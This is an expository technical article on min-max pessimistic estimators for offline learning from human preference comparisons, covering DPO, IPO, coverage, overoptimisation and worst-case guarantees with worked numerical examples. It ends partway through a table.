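# Min-max estimators for offline learning from human preferences and their worst-case guarantees

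## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline preference learning trains a decision rule on a fixed set of human judgments, each recording which of two options a person preferred. It is mainly used for language models. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. "Offline" means that all the judgments are collected before training starts, so nobody judges the new answers that the model begins to give as training changes it.

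Learning from a fixed set of comparisons is difficult mostly because the set holds plenty of evidence about some responses and almost none about others. An algorithm that treats its estimates for both as equally reliable can produce a model whose typical responses no one ever judged. Min-max estimators instead choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function still consistent with the comparisons. Their worst-case guarantee is roughly that the chosen policy is almost as good as any policy that the data represent well.

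### Prompts, responses and labelled pairs

A policy π, such as a language model, assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Most of the theory treats a whole response as one choice with no later consequences, a setting called a contextual bandit. To build a dataset, someone draws a prompt, draws two responses to it independently from a data policy π_data, and shows both to a person, who picks one. Each record holds the prompt x, the winning response w and the losing response l.

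Training also needs a starting model, the reference policy π_ref, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on good example answers. Theorists often assume that π_ref and π_data are the same, as in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives them separate symbols. In real datasets, the two policies often differ. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used labelled summaries of Reddit posts that came from a different, though similarly trained, model than their own. They also used 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown language model, and for these they had to make a reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the winning responses. The distinction matters because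 the human comparisons cover responses drawn from π_data, while the usual training penalty measures distance from π_ref.

### From choices to rewards

The usual way to turn wins and losses into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

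P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a win rate of about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Under this model, no reward function can fit cyclic preferences, in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

Since the formula uses only the gaps between rewards, adding a constant to every reward for the same prompt doesn't change its predictions. Rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons determine r only up to an arbitrary function of x. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ by such a function, and show that equivalent rewards lead to the same policy under the standard training objective. Enough data can determine the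 size of the gaps, because doubling every reward would change a predicted win rate of 73% to 88%.

Fitting a reward means choosing, from some class of functions (in practice a neural network with a single numerical output), the r under which the recorded choices are most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the average over the data of

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

If a beats b in eight of ten comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. If a won all ten, no finite gap would fit best, because every increase makes the record more probable. Such one-sided records are common in small samples. A response with a true win rate of 80% wins three comparisons out of three a little over half the time. Azar and colleagues point out that in practice the values from reward networks stay well short of infinity, and that regularising the network helps.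 They think this underfitting helps keep the final policy reasonable.

### The KL-regularised objective

With a fitted reward r̂ in hand, the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), looks for the policy that maximises

E_π(r̂(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability onto responses that π_ref rarely gives. The coefficient β > 0 sets how heavily the objective penalizes the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty should keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy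 where the reward model is accurate, and much of the case for min-max estimators depends on the answer.

Optimising this objective directly requires sampling from the model throughout training, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum by minimising a single loss on the recorded pairs. Its derivation takes four steps.

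1. Solve for the best policy. For any reward r, the maximiser of the regularised objective is π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that, for each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π_r.

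2. Invert the formula. Taking logarithms expresses the reward through its own best policy: r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). This looks useless at first, because Z(x) runs over every possible text and is very expensive even to estimate.

3. Cancel the normaliser. The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to x. It is therefore just the kind of per-prompt constant that drops out of the Bradley-Terry model, and the gap r(x, w) − r(x, l) involves only the probabilities of w and l under π_r and π_ref.

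4. Substitute into the likelihood. Put that gap into the maximum-likelihood loss and let the trainable policy π stand in for π_r. The result, averaged over the data, is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)) ).

DPO still fits a reward, but writes it in terms of the policy, with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response some probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of this form, so the change of variables loses no generality. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the alternatives. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. However, the derivation concerns exact optima,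 and DPO can go wrong where the data leave out responses.

When β is small, even a modest fitted gap almost entirely overrides the reference policy, whether or not the gap is correct. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, and the better one has the 80% win rate from above. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response 80% of the time. At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the odds in its favour are 16 to 1. At β = 0.1, their default elsewhere, the odds are about a million to one.

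### IPO, the squared-loss variant

Azar and colleagues trace a weakness of DPO to its unbounded rewards. If response a always beats response b in the data, only an infinite reward gap fits the comparisons, and the optimal policy never produces b, whatever the value of β. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), defines the reward of y as the probability that y beats a new response sampled from the data policy. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The definition also does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption.

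The closed-form policy and its inversion go through as before, but the method now matches log-ratios to a target by squared error. Write h for log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)), which is DPO's gap without the factor β. The IPO loss is the average over the data of

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO's target of 1/(2β) comes from using each pair in both orders, with target 1/β for the win and 0 for the loss. The two squared errors add up to twice the squared distance between h and 1/(2β), plus a constant. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's rises once h passes 1/(2β). If there are only two responses, the reference and data policies choose each half the time, and a is always preferred, then the optimal IPO policy chooses a with probability σ(1/(2β)). This is about 62% at β = 1 and a little over 99% at β = 0.1. The optimal DPO policy chooses a 100% of the time in both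 cases.

Papers differ on which policy supplies the opposing responses in IPO's win rate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) samples them from π_ref, while Azar and colleagues sample them from the data policy. This choice changes the optimum when the two policies differ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the IPO solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference policy, in which the sampling distribution and reference policy appear as separate terms.

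### Comparators, density ratios and coverage

Let J(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π. The suboptimality of the learned policy π̂ relative to a comparator policy π is J(π) − J(π̂). The comparator can be any policy, not only the optimal one. This matters when the best response never appeared in the data, because no guarantee against the optimal policy is then possible in general, but a guarantee against the best policy represented in the data may still be possible.

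The density ratio makes "represent" precise. For a response y it is π(y | x) / π_data(y | x). Consider a prompt with only three possible responses, and two policies P and Q:

| Response | Data policy | P | Ratio for P | Q | Ratio for Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer | 0.400 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Long answer | 0.595 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd answer | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100 |

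A thousand comparisons on this prompt contain two thousand sampled responses, of which about 800 are the short answer and about 10 are the odd one. P's density ratio never exceeds 2, so P is a bounded-ratio comparator with constant C = 2. For Q, the constant has to be 100.

Suppose the fitted reward is exact except that it overrates the odd answer by 2. The average error over the data policy is 0.005 × 2 = 0.01, small enough to go unnoticed. Over Q it is 0.5 × 2 = 1, a hundred times as large. Over P it is zero, and any other errors with the same average size on the data would average at most 0.02 over P. In general, a policy whose ratio stays below C gives each response at most C times the weight the data policy gives it, so the average size of the error grows by a factor of at most C.

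A method has a single-policy coverage guarantee if the data need to cover only the comparator. Such a method can compete with P using a moderate amount of data, even if the data cover Q very badly. All-policy coverage requires the data to cover every policy the learner could output, including Q and the policy that always gives the odd answer, whose ratio is 200. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, regard uniform coverage as extremely hard to achieve for language models because there are exponentially many possible responses.

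Huang and colleagues describe single-policy coverage as the gold standard of sample efficiency. A method with this guarantee never does much worse than the policy that produced the data, because that policy has a density ratio of exactly 1 to itself. Methods that simply maximise the fitted reward typically have only all-policy guarantees.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's true quality falls while the learned reward, or the training objective, still improves. Xiong and colleagues illustrate it with a plot adapted from 2023 work by Gao and colleagues, in which a proxy reward model is trained on responses from the starting model. Early in training, the proxy agrees well with the "gold" reward that represents true quality. As the proxy score rises, the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on, and the two rewards diverge.

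The three-response example shows how this differs from ordinary overfitting. Let the true rewards be 1 for the short answer, 0.5 for the long one and 0 for the odd one. The faulty fit scores the odd answer at 2, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the odd answer and earns a true reward of 0, whereas the data policy earned about 0.70. Held-out comparisons, the standard check for overfitting, would help little here. They are drawn from the same data policy and contain the odd answer so rarely that the faulty reward predicts them almost perfectly.

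Huang and colleagues call the phenomenon counterfactual because it concerns what would happen if the model gave responses that the data policy seldom gave. Overfitting makes the problem worse, since the estimates for rare responses rest on the fewest records, but a fit that is good on average over the data does not remove it. Experience with online training suggests that fresh judgments of the model's current answers reduce the problem, but collecting them is expensive and, in many settings, impractical.

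In 2023 it was unclear whether DPO, which has no separate reward model, would also suffer from overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues left the question open and wondered whether a slight late decline in their dialogue results was an example. According to Huang and colleagues, later experiments have found overoptimisation in both DPO and RLHF. Huang and colleagues ask whether the data lack the necessary information, in which case no algorithm can help, or whether current algorithms use the data badly. Earlier theory of offline reinforcement learning points to the second explanation.

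### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a fixed log of actions with numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and often involves many steps rather than one. By 2020, several algorithms penalised actions that the log covered poorly, with good empirical results. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explained theoretically why such penalties work.

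The simplest case Jin and colleagues consider is a bandit, which has a set of actions, each with an unknown mean reward and each tried some number of times. The natural policy takes the action with the highest average reward in the log. But an action tried only once has a very noisy average, so this policy tends to pick actions whose averages are high by chance. With 100 actions whose true means are all zero, one trial each and noise of standard deviation 1, the expected highest average is about 2.5. With 100 trials each, it would be about 0.25. They call this problem spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data.

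The same thing happens with a reward fitted to comparisons. Leaving out the KL terms, the decomposition that Xiong and colleagues use reads

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π(r − r̂) + E_π̂(r̂ − r) + (E_π(r̂) − E_π̂(r̂)).

The final bracket is at most zero if π̂ maximises r̂. The error under the comparator, E_π(r − r̂), is comparatively easy to bound because the comparator does not depend on the data. The error under the learned policy, E_π̂(r̂ − r), is harder to bound because it measures how much r̂ overestimates the reward of the policy that the algorithm chose using r̂.

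Pessimism means scoring each option by a low estimate of its value, so that E_π̂(r̂ − r) cannot be positive. Jin and colleagues subtract from every estimate a penalty Γ at least as large as its probable error. Online methods add a quantity of this sort as a bonus to encourage exploration, so the change is only one of sign. For the bandit the argument is short:

- Suppose every average lies within Γ(a) of the true mean, and let L(a) be the average minus Γ(a). Then L(a) is never above the true mean of a, and never more than 2Γ(a) below it.
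- The algorithm picks the action â with the largest L. The true mean of â is at least L(â), which is at least L(a) for any other action a.
- So â falls short of a by at most 2Γ(a).

The bound depends only on the uncertainty about the comparator a, so it does not get worse when the log contains little data about bad actions. This is the simplest form of single-policy coverage. Jin and colleagues extend the result to problems with many steps. For problems with linear structure, they also show that no method can improve on it by more than factors of dimension and horizon, because some uncertainty about the optimal policy is unavoidable.

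Penalizing every action separately can be too cautious, because it may set all the estimates to their lowest values at once, even when no single function consistent with the data is that low everywhere. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) therefore build a plausible set, which they call a "version space", for each policy. It contains every value function (a prediction of total future reward) that fits the log almost as well as the best one. They score each policy by the lowest value that any function in its set gives it at the starting state, then choose the policy with the highest score.

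The resulting guarantee holds against any comparator that the log covers, and a bounded density ratio is enough for coverage. If the ratio is at most C and the function class contains the right answers, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of records. The algorithm with the strongest guarantee requires too much computation to be practical, so Xie and colleagues also propose an efficient version with a slightly weaker guarantee. Min-max estimators for preference data use the same design, with a plausible set made up of reward functions that fit the human comparisons.

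## How the min-max estimator is built

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) give four steps for building a min-max estimator from human comparisons. The steps apply to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks.

1. Fit a reward r̂ from the class by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the plausible set R. It contains every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood, added up over all the records, is within a threshold ζ of r̂'s.
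3. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward over that set, minus the reward of a fixed baseline policy π_base. Writing J_r(π) for the expected reward of π when r is the true reward, the score is the minimum over r in R of J_r(π) − J_r(π_base).
4. Output the policy with the highest score.

A greedy learner skips the middle two steps and simply maximises r̂.

Zhan and colleagues define their algorithm, FREEHAND, for trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A text response is a trajectory in which each action appends a token. The reward may depend on the whole sequence, which suits feedback from people who judge whole answers. If the effects of actions are unknown, as they might be for a robot, the algorithm also builds a second set, containing plausible dynamics, and takes the minimum over both sets. This step is unnecessary for language models because appending a token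 has only one possible result.

### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and c rarely appears in the data. We measure rewards relative to b, so b has a reward of zero. From the comparisons, we estimate a reward of 0.2 ± 0.05 for a and 0.5 ± 0.6 for c.

| Response | Fitted value | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
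| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The greedy learner picks c, whose worst-case value is −0.1. The min-max learner picks a, whose worst-case value is 0.15. If the true values are −0.05 for c and 0.2 for a, the greedy learner gets 0.25 less than the min-max learner.

Caution can lose more than that. If the fitted values are exactly right, the min-max learner loses 0.3 by choosing a, and if the true values are 1.1 for c and 0.15 for a, it loses 0.95. With only one uncertain response, c is probably the better choice. The argument for pessimism is stronger when there are thousands of responses like c, as with any language model, because the highest estimate is then likely to be high mostly by chance, as in the bandit with 100 actions.

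### How wide the plausible set is

If a beats b in eight of ten comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.39. With ζ = 2, roughly the value that gives a 95% confidence interval for a single gap, the plausible gaps run from about −0.02 to 3.33. With 800 wins in 1,000 comparisons, they run from 1.23 to 1.55. The interval narrows because ζ limits the total loss of log-likelihood, so more comparisons mean less loss is allowed per comparison. Its width shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

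The set also handles one-sided records, which have no finite best fit. If a won all three of its comparisons with b, every gap of about 0.05 or more is plausible. A greedy learner uses the largest lead for a that the reward class allows, while the min-max learner uses the smallest plausible lead, about 0.05. After ten wins out of ten, that smallest lead rises to about 1.5. The set places no such limits on a response that was never compared with anything, unless the reward class ties its value to that of other responses.

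Zhan and colleagues set ζ to a constant times log(N/δ), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and N, the bracketing number, is the number of pairs of upper and lower bounds needed to enclose every preference model in the class to within 1/n. For linear rewards with d features, log N grows roughly as d log n. With this threshold, the true reward lies in the plausible set with high probability, provided that the class contains it. The theory does not specify the constant, so practitioners have to tune the threshold.

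Choosing the size of the confidence set involves a trade-off, which Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) explain for data with numerical rewards in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*. A smaller set gives a better bound on the learner's loss, and a set containing only the true reward would bring the loss to zero. But the argument requires the true reward to be in the set. If a tight threshold excludes it, a policy's worst-case score can exceed its true value.

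### Why the score subtracts a baseline

Comparisons cannot determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards, so r − 1000 is as plausible as r. Without the baseline, subtracting ever larger constants would push every policy's lowest expected reward towards minus infinity, and the estimator could not tell which policy is better. Subtracting J_r(π_base) prevents this because both policies answer the same prompts, so the constants cancel.

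Limiting rewards to a fixed range would also keep the minimum from falling without bound, but not in a useful way. If the range starts at 0, the minimization can still shift all the rewards for a prompt down until the worst response has reward 0. Each policy's score is then the amount by which its reward exceeds that of the worst response, which the data may hardly cover.

For any single reward function, the baseline term is the same for every policy, so *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) omits it when building a set of near-optimal policies. The term must stay in a minimum over rewards, because its value depends on the reward and different policies have different worst-case rewards.

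The choice of baseline can change which policy the min-max learner picks. If c replaces b as the baseline in the three-response example, the worst-case lead over c is 0.15 − 1.1 = −0.95 for a, −1.1 for b, and 0 for c itself. The learner therefore picks c, which it rejected when b was the baseline.

The baseline always scores 0, so the winning policy scores at least 0 and is at least as good as the baseline under every plausible reward. If the set of plausible rewards contains the true one, the learned policy is therefore no worse than the baseline. This guarantee is weak if the baseline is bad. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced the data as the baseline, so that the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that produced the data. They estimate the baseline's reward by averaging r over one side of the recorded pairs, which adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n).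 This requires samples from the data policy but not its probabilities.

Suppose the data policy, which is also the baseline, gives response a 50% of the time, b 49% of the time and c 1% of the time. The highest-scoring policy then gives a 99% of the time and c 1% of the time. It moves all of b's probability to a because a is better than b in every plausible case. It leaves c's probability unchanged because c could be good or bad, so changing it either way could do worse than the baseline.

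The baseline also enters the bound on the learner's suboptimality. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that for linear rewards, the bound depends on the uncertainty in the difference between the comparator and the baseline. This uncertainty is zero if the two are the same policy. Zhan and colleagues note that Cheng and colleagues (2022) also subtract a baseline in an earlier method for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but to make the output robust. Rewards are observed directly in that setting, so there is no unknown constant to cancel.

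### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had already worked out a case where the inner minimum has an exact formula. They assume the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, φ is typically the pre-trained network with its last layer removed.

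Let Σ be the average, over the records, of zzᵀ, where z = φ(x, w) − φ(x, l) is the difference between the features of the winner and the loser. If θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the plausible set consists of the weights θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ − θ̂) ≤ f².

This is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. It is narrow in directions where the recorded pairs often differ and long in directions where they rarely do. The small constant λ keeps it finite where they never differ. Its radius f is a constant times

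√( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),

where B limits the length of θ and L limits the length of φ. The quantity γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)) is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a reward gap of LB. It shrinks quickly as the possible gaps grow: 1/γ is about 5 for LB = 1, 22 for LB = 3 and 150 for LB = 5. If one response almost always beats another, even many comparisons give little information about the exact size of the gap.

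Now let u be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus a fixed vector v that acts as the baseline. The lowest value of θ · u over the ellipsoid is

θ̂ · u − f · √( uᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ u ).

This is because moving θ away from θ̂ by a vector e changes the score by e · u, which equals the dot product of (Σ + λI)^(1/2) e and (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) u. The first vector has length at most f, so the dot product is lowest when that vector has length f and points in the opposite direction to the second. Its value is then −f times the length of the second vector. If the limit B cuts off part of the ellipsoid, the true minimum may be somewhat higher, which makes the formula conservative. The max-min problem therefore becomes a single maximisation of the fitted reward minus an uncertainty penalty.

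Zhu and colleagues show why v matters with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them provides no information about its weight. With v = 0, the square root in the penalty for the first response is about 1/√λ, which is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), the shared feature cancels and the square root is never more than 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v, as a rule of thumb.

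The three-response example fits this framework if each response has its own feature and every comparison is against b. With λ = 0, each interval's half-width is f divided by the square root of that response's share of the comparisons. The interval for c is 12 times as wide as the interval for a, so a must have appeared in 144 times as many comparisons.

An ellipsoid has no corners, so a and c cannot both take their lowest values at once, and occasionally giving c improves the worst case. A policy that gives c about 5% of the time and a otherwise has a worst-case value of 0.159, compared with 0.15 for always giving a. If a and c could take their lowest values together, any use of c would reduce the worst-case value.

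An ellipsoid is not always the better shape. Li and colleagues compare several shapes for linear rewards, again with numerical rewards in the data. After a change of coordinates, the ellipsoid becomes a ball and matches the version space of Xie and colleagues. A box in the same coordinates generalises the older approach of penalising each action separately. To contain the true weights with the required probability, their ball needs a radius √d times the half-width of the box, so the box fits entirely inside the ball. The worst-case value over the box is therefore never lower than over the ball, and the box's guarantee is at least as good up to logarithmic factors.

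Zhu and colleagues also construct a linear problem with four responses and prove that the greedy learner's expected suboptimality on it is at least 0.1, however many comparisons it has. On the same problem, the pessimistic learner's suboptimality shrinks as 1/√n. They designed the problem to separate the two methods, so the result does not show how often the greedy learner fails this way in practice.

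The construction extends to rankings of K responses, with Σ averaged over all the pairs in each ranking. It does not extend directly to a reward network whose features change during training. For that case, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations from offline reinforcement learning, or a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, as OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They see their analysis as a theoretical reason for such a penalty. However, the estimator's own penalty shrinks as comparisons accumulate, while a KL penalty depends only on the distance from the original model.

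FREEHAND does not need fixed features because it builds its plausible set directly from the likelihood. When Zhan and colleagues restrict it to linear rewards, they recover Zhu and colleagues' sample size, up to logarithmic factors.

### The penalised form

In general, step 4 of FREEHAND is computationally hard. Finding the score of even one policy means searching the plausible set for its worst reward, and the learner has to do this while also searching over policies. Zhan and colleagues therefore propose replacing the threshold with a weight η on the likelihood. The learner looks for the policy that maximises

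min over r of [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) − η · (log-likelihood of r) ].

The minimum now runs over the whole reward class. A reward that gives the policy a low value still lowers the score, but the objective adds a penalty if that reward fits the comparisons poorly. A large η keeps the worst-case reward close to r̂, so the learner behaves almost greedily, while a small η permits rewards that fit much worse. In this form, gradient steps can train the policy and the reward together. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses repeated policy updates and measures values relative to a baseline policy in its analysis.

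The penalised form comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, but a fixed weight does not reproduce a fixed threshold, because the weight that matches a given threshold differs from policy to policy. In the three-response example, suppose the log-likelihood falls off quadratically and is 2 below its maximum at the ends of each interval. For a response whose interval has half-width s, the constrained form subtracts s from the fitted value, whereas the penalised form subtracts s²/(8η). The deduction for c is therefore 12 times the deduction for a in the constrained form and 144 times in the penalised form.

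At η = 0.1, a scores about 0.197 and c scores 0.05, so the learner ranks a higher. At η = 0.2, a scores about 0.198 and c scores 0.275, so it ranks c higher. Tuning η therefore sets how much uncertainty to tolerate, as tuning ζ does, but η's scale is harder to interpret.

### The regret form

Another estimator minimises worst-case regret. For each policy π, it finds the largest value of

J_r(π′) − J_r(π)

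over all plausible rewards r and all comparators π′ whose density ratio is at most C. It outputs the policy for which this largest value is smallest. It needs no separate baseline, because the per-prompt constants cancel between π′ and π. If π_base were the only comparator allowed, the worst-case regret would be the score from step 3 with its sign reversed, and the two estimators would choose the same policy. The regret form differs in letting the comparator vary along with the reward.

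The limit on the density ratio is essential. The data policy from before has a at 50%, b at 49% and c at 1%, so with C = 2, no comparator gives c more than 2% of the time. If each value can fall anywhere in its interval independently of the others, a policy that always gives a has a worst-case regret of 0.02 × (1.1 − 0.15) = 0.019, while one that always gives c has one of 0.35. The best policy gives c about 1.5% of the time and has a worst-case regret of about 0.005.

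With C = 100, a comparator may give c every time, so missing out on a possible reward of 1.1 can now add a lot to the regret. The best policy therefore gives c about 73% of the time, with a worst-case regret of 0.26, even though the estimator is meant to be cautious and c is the response whose reward is least certain.

The three forms need different inputs, in addition to a reward class that contains the true reward:

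| Form | What it optimises | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained | Worst-case lead over the baseline | The threshold ζ and samples from the baseline |
| Penalised | The same lead, with a charge for poor fit | The weight η and samples from the baseline |
| Regret | Worst-case shortfall against bounded-ratio comparators | The threshold ζ, the constant C and the data policy's probabilities |

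The last row is the most demanding because checking a comparator's density ratio requires π_data(y | x) for any response the comparator might give, including responses that are not in the dataset. Developers who sampled the responses from their own model can compute these probabilities. Developers training on the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used could not, because those responses came from an unknown language model. The constrained form of the estimator uses neither C nor these probabilities. C appears only in its suboptimality bound, which holds for every value of C at once.

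Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give a regret rule that does not fix C in advance, for ordinary offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. For each plausible model of the environment, they measure the learner's regret against the model's optimal policy and subtract a penalty that is large when the data leave the values along that policy's path uncertain. Models whose optimal policy is poorly covered therefore have less influence on the choice. A second version divides the regret by the square root of the uncertainty term, which gives a better dependence on coverage when coverage is unknown.

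### Two kinds of pessimism

Liu and colleagues also distinguish two principles that earlier work had both called pessimism. Policy-centric pessimism finds the worst plausible model for each policy and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. Value-centric pessimism finds the plausible model in which the best achievable value is lowest and chooses the policy that is optimal in that model. FREEHAND and the linear algorithm are both policy-centric.

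The two rules can pick different actions even when there are only two actions, x and y, and two plausible models. In the first model, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. The policy-centric rule picks x, since its worst case is 0.49 and y's is 0. The value-centric rule selects the second model, because its best achievable value is only 0.51, and so picks y. If the first model is true, y falls short of the best action by 1, while x falls short by at most 0.02 under either model.

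Researchers have used the value-centric rule because some methods estimate only the value of optimal behaviour, so they cannot evaluate an arbitrary policy in a given model. Reward functions fitted to comparisons of whole responses do not have this limitation, because one can estimate any policy's reward by sampling its responses and averaging their rewards.

If the learner may randomise, the policy-centric rule selects an even split between x and y instead of x alone, because the split earns 0.5 in both models and x guarantees only 0.49. This raises the guarantee by 0.01 but earns 0.5 less than x in the first model. Minimising worst-case regret gives x a probability of about 98%, which earns at most about 0.02 less than the best choice in either model.

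## Why it matches every policy the data covers

The constrained estimator, with the data policy as its baseline, is almost as good as every bounded-ratio comparator at once. The proof is short when the reward class is finite. Let N be the number of reward functions in the class and r⋆ the true one. Suppose also that, under each of these functions, two responses to the same prompt differ in reward by at most R. (From here on, R is this number and not the plausible set.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every comparator π whose density ratio never exceeds C satisfies

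J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ κ · √( 3C · log(2N/δ) / n ), where κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

One such comparator draws C responses from the data policy and keeps the one with the highest true reward. A response can only be chosen if it is among the C draws, so its probability is at most C times its probability under the data policy. With C = 4, the learned policy is therefore compared with one that always picks the best of four responses. The comparison usually excludes a policy that always gives one excellent response, because a comparator with ratio at most C has to spread its probability over responses that make up at least 1/C of the data policy's output.

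### The proof in five steps

The true lead of a policy π is J(π) − J(π_data), and its score S(π) is the lowest lead that any plausible reward gives it. Let ε be the largest root-mean-square error of any plausible reward in the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, where the mean is over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from π_data.

1. The true reward is probably in the plausible set. Take any reward r in the class, and divide the probability it gives to the recorded choices by the probability r⋆ gives them. If a response truly wins with probability p, and r puts this at q, the expected ratio for one comparison is p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1. The records are independent, so the expected ratio for the whole dataset is also 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 reaches 2N/δ with probability at most δ/(2N). Adding this up over all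 N functions, the chance that any of them reaches it is at most δ/2. Otherwise, the best-fitting reward r̂ beats r⋆ by less than log(2N/δ) in log-likelihood, so a threshold of ζ = log(2N/δ) keeps r⋆ in the set.

2. The learned policy's true lead is at least its score. S(π̂) is a minimum over a set that contains r⋆, so it cannot exceed the lead that r⋆ gives.

3. The learned policy's score is at least the comparator's, S(π̂) ≥ S(π), because π̂ has the highest score of all policies.

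4. The suboptimality is therefore at most the comparator's true lead minus the comparator's score. This is the error that the worst plausible reward makes in valuing π. The learned policy no longer appears in the bound.

5. The data control this error. Let r_π be the plausible reward that gives π its lowest lead, and let e = r⋆ − r_π. The error is the average of e(x, y) − e(x, y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π_data. Drawing both from π_data gives the same average if each pair has weight w = π(y | x)/π_data(y | x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the weighted average is at most the square root of the average of w² times the square root of the average of (e(x, y) − e(x, y′))². The second square root is at most ε. The average of w² over the data policy equals the average of w over π, which is at most C. The suboptimality is therefore at most √C · ε.

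The square root on C comes from measuring errors by their root mean square. The average absolute error could instead grow by a factor of C from the data policy to π, as in the earlier example of the short and odd answers. The last step also uses only the comparator's average density ratio, which can be far below the maximum ratio.

Li and colleagues use the same argument for data with numerical rewards. Steps 2 to 4 need nothing from the data except a set that contains the truth.

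### The steps in numbers

Take the short, long and odd answers again, with data shares of 40%, 59.5% and 0.5% and true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the plausible set contains only the true reward and the faulty fit that gives the odd answer a reward of 2. This is realistic for a thousand comparisons and a threshold of 20, because the odd answer would appear in only about ten comparisons, which would lower the faulty reward's log-likelihood by only about 5 on average. The average drop would reach 20 after about 4,300 comparisons.

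The min-max learner gives the short answer 99.5% of the time and the odd one 0.5%. Compare it with always giving the short answer, a policy whose density ratio is 2.5:

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Comparator's score | 0.2925 |
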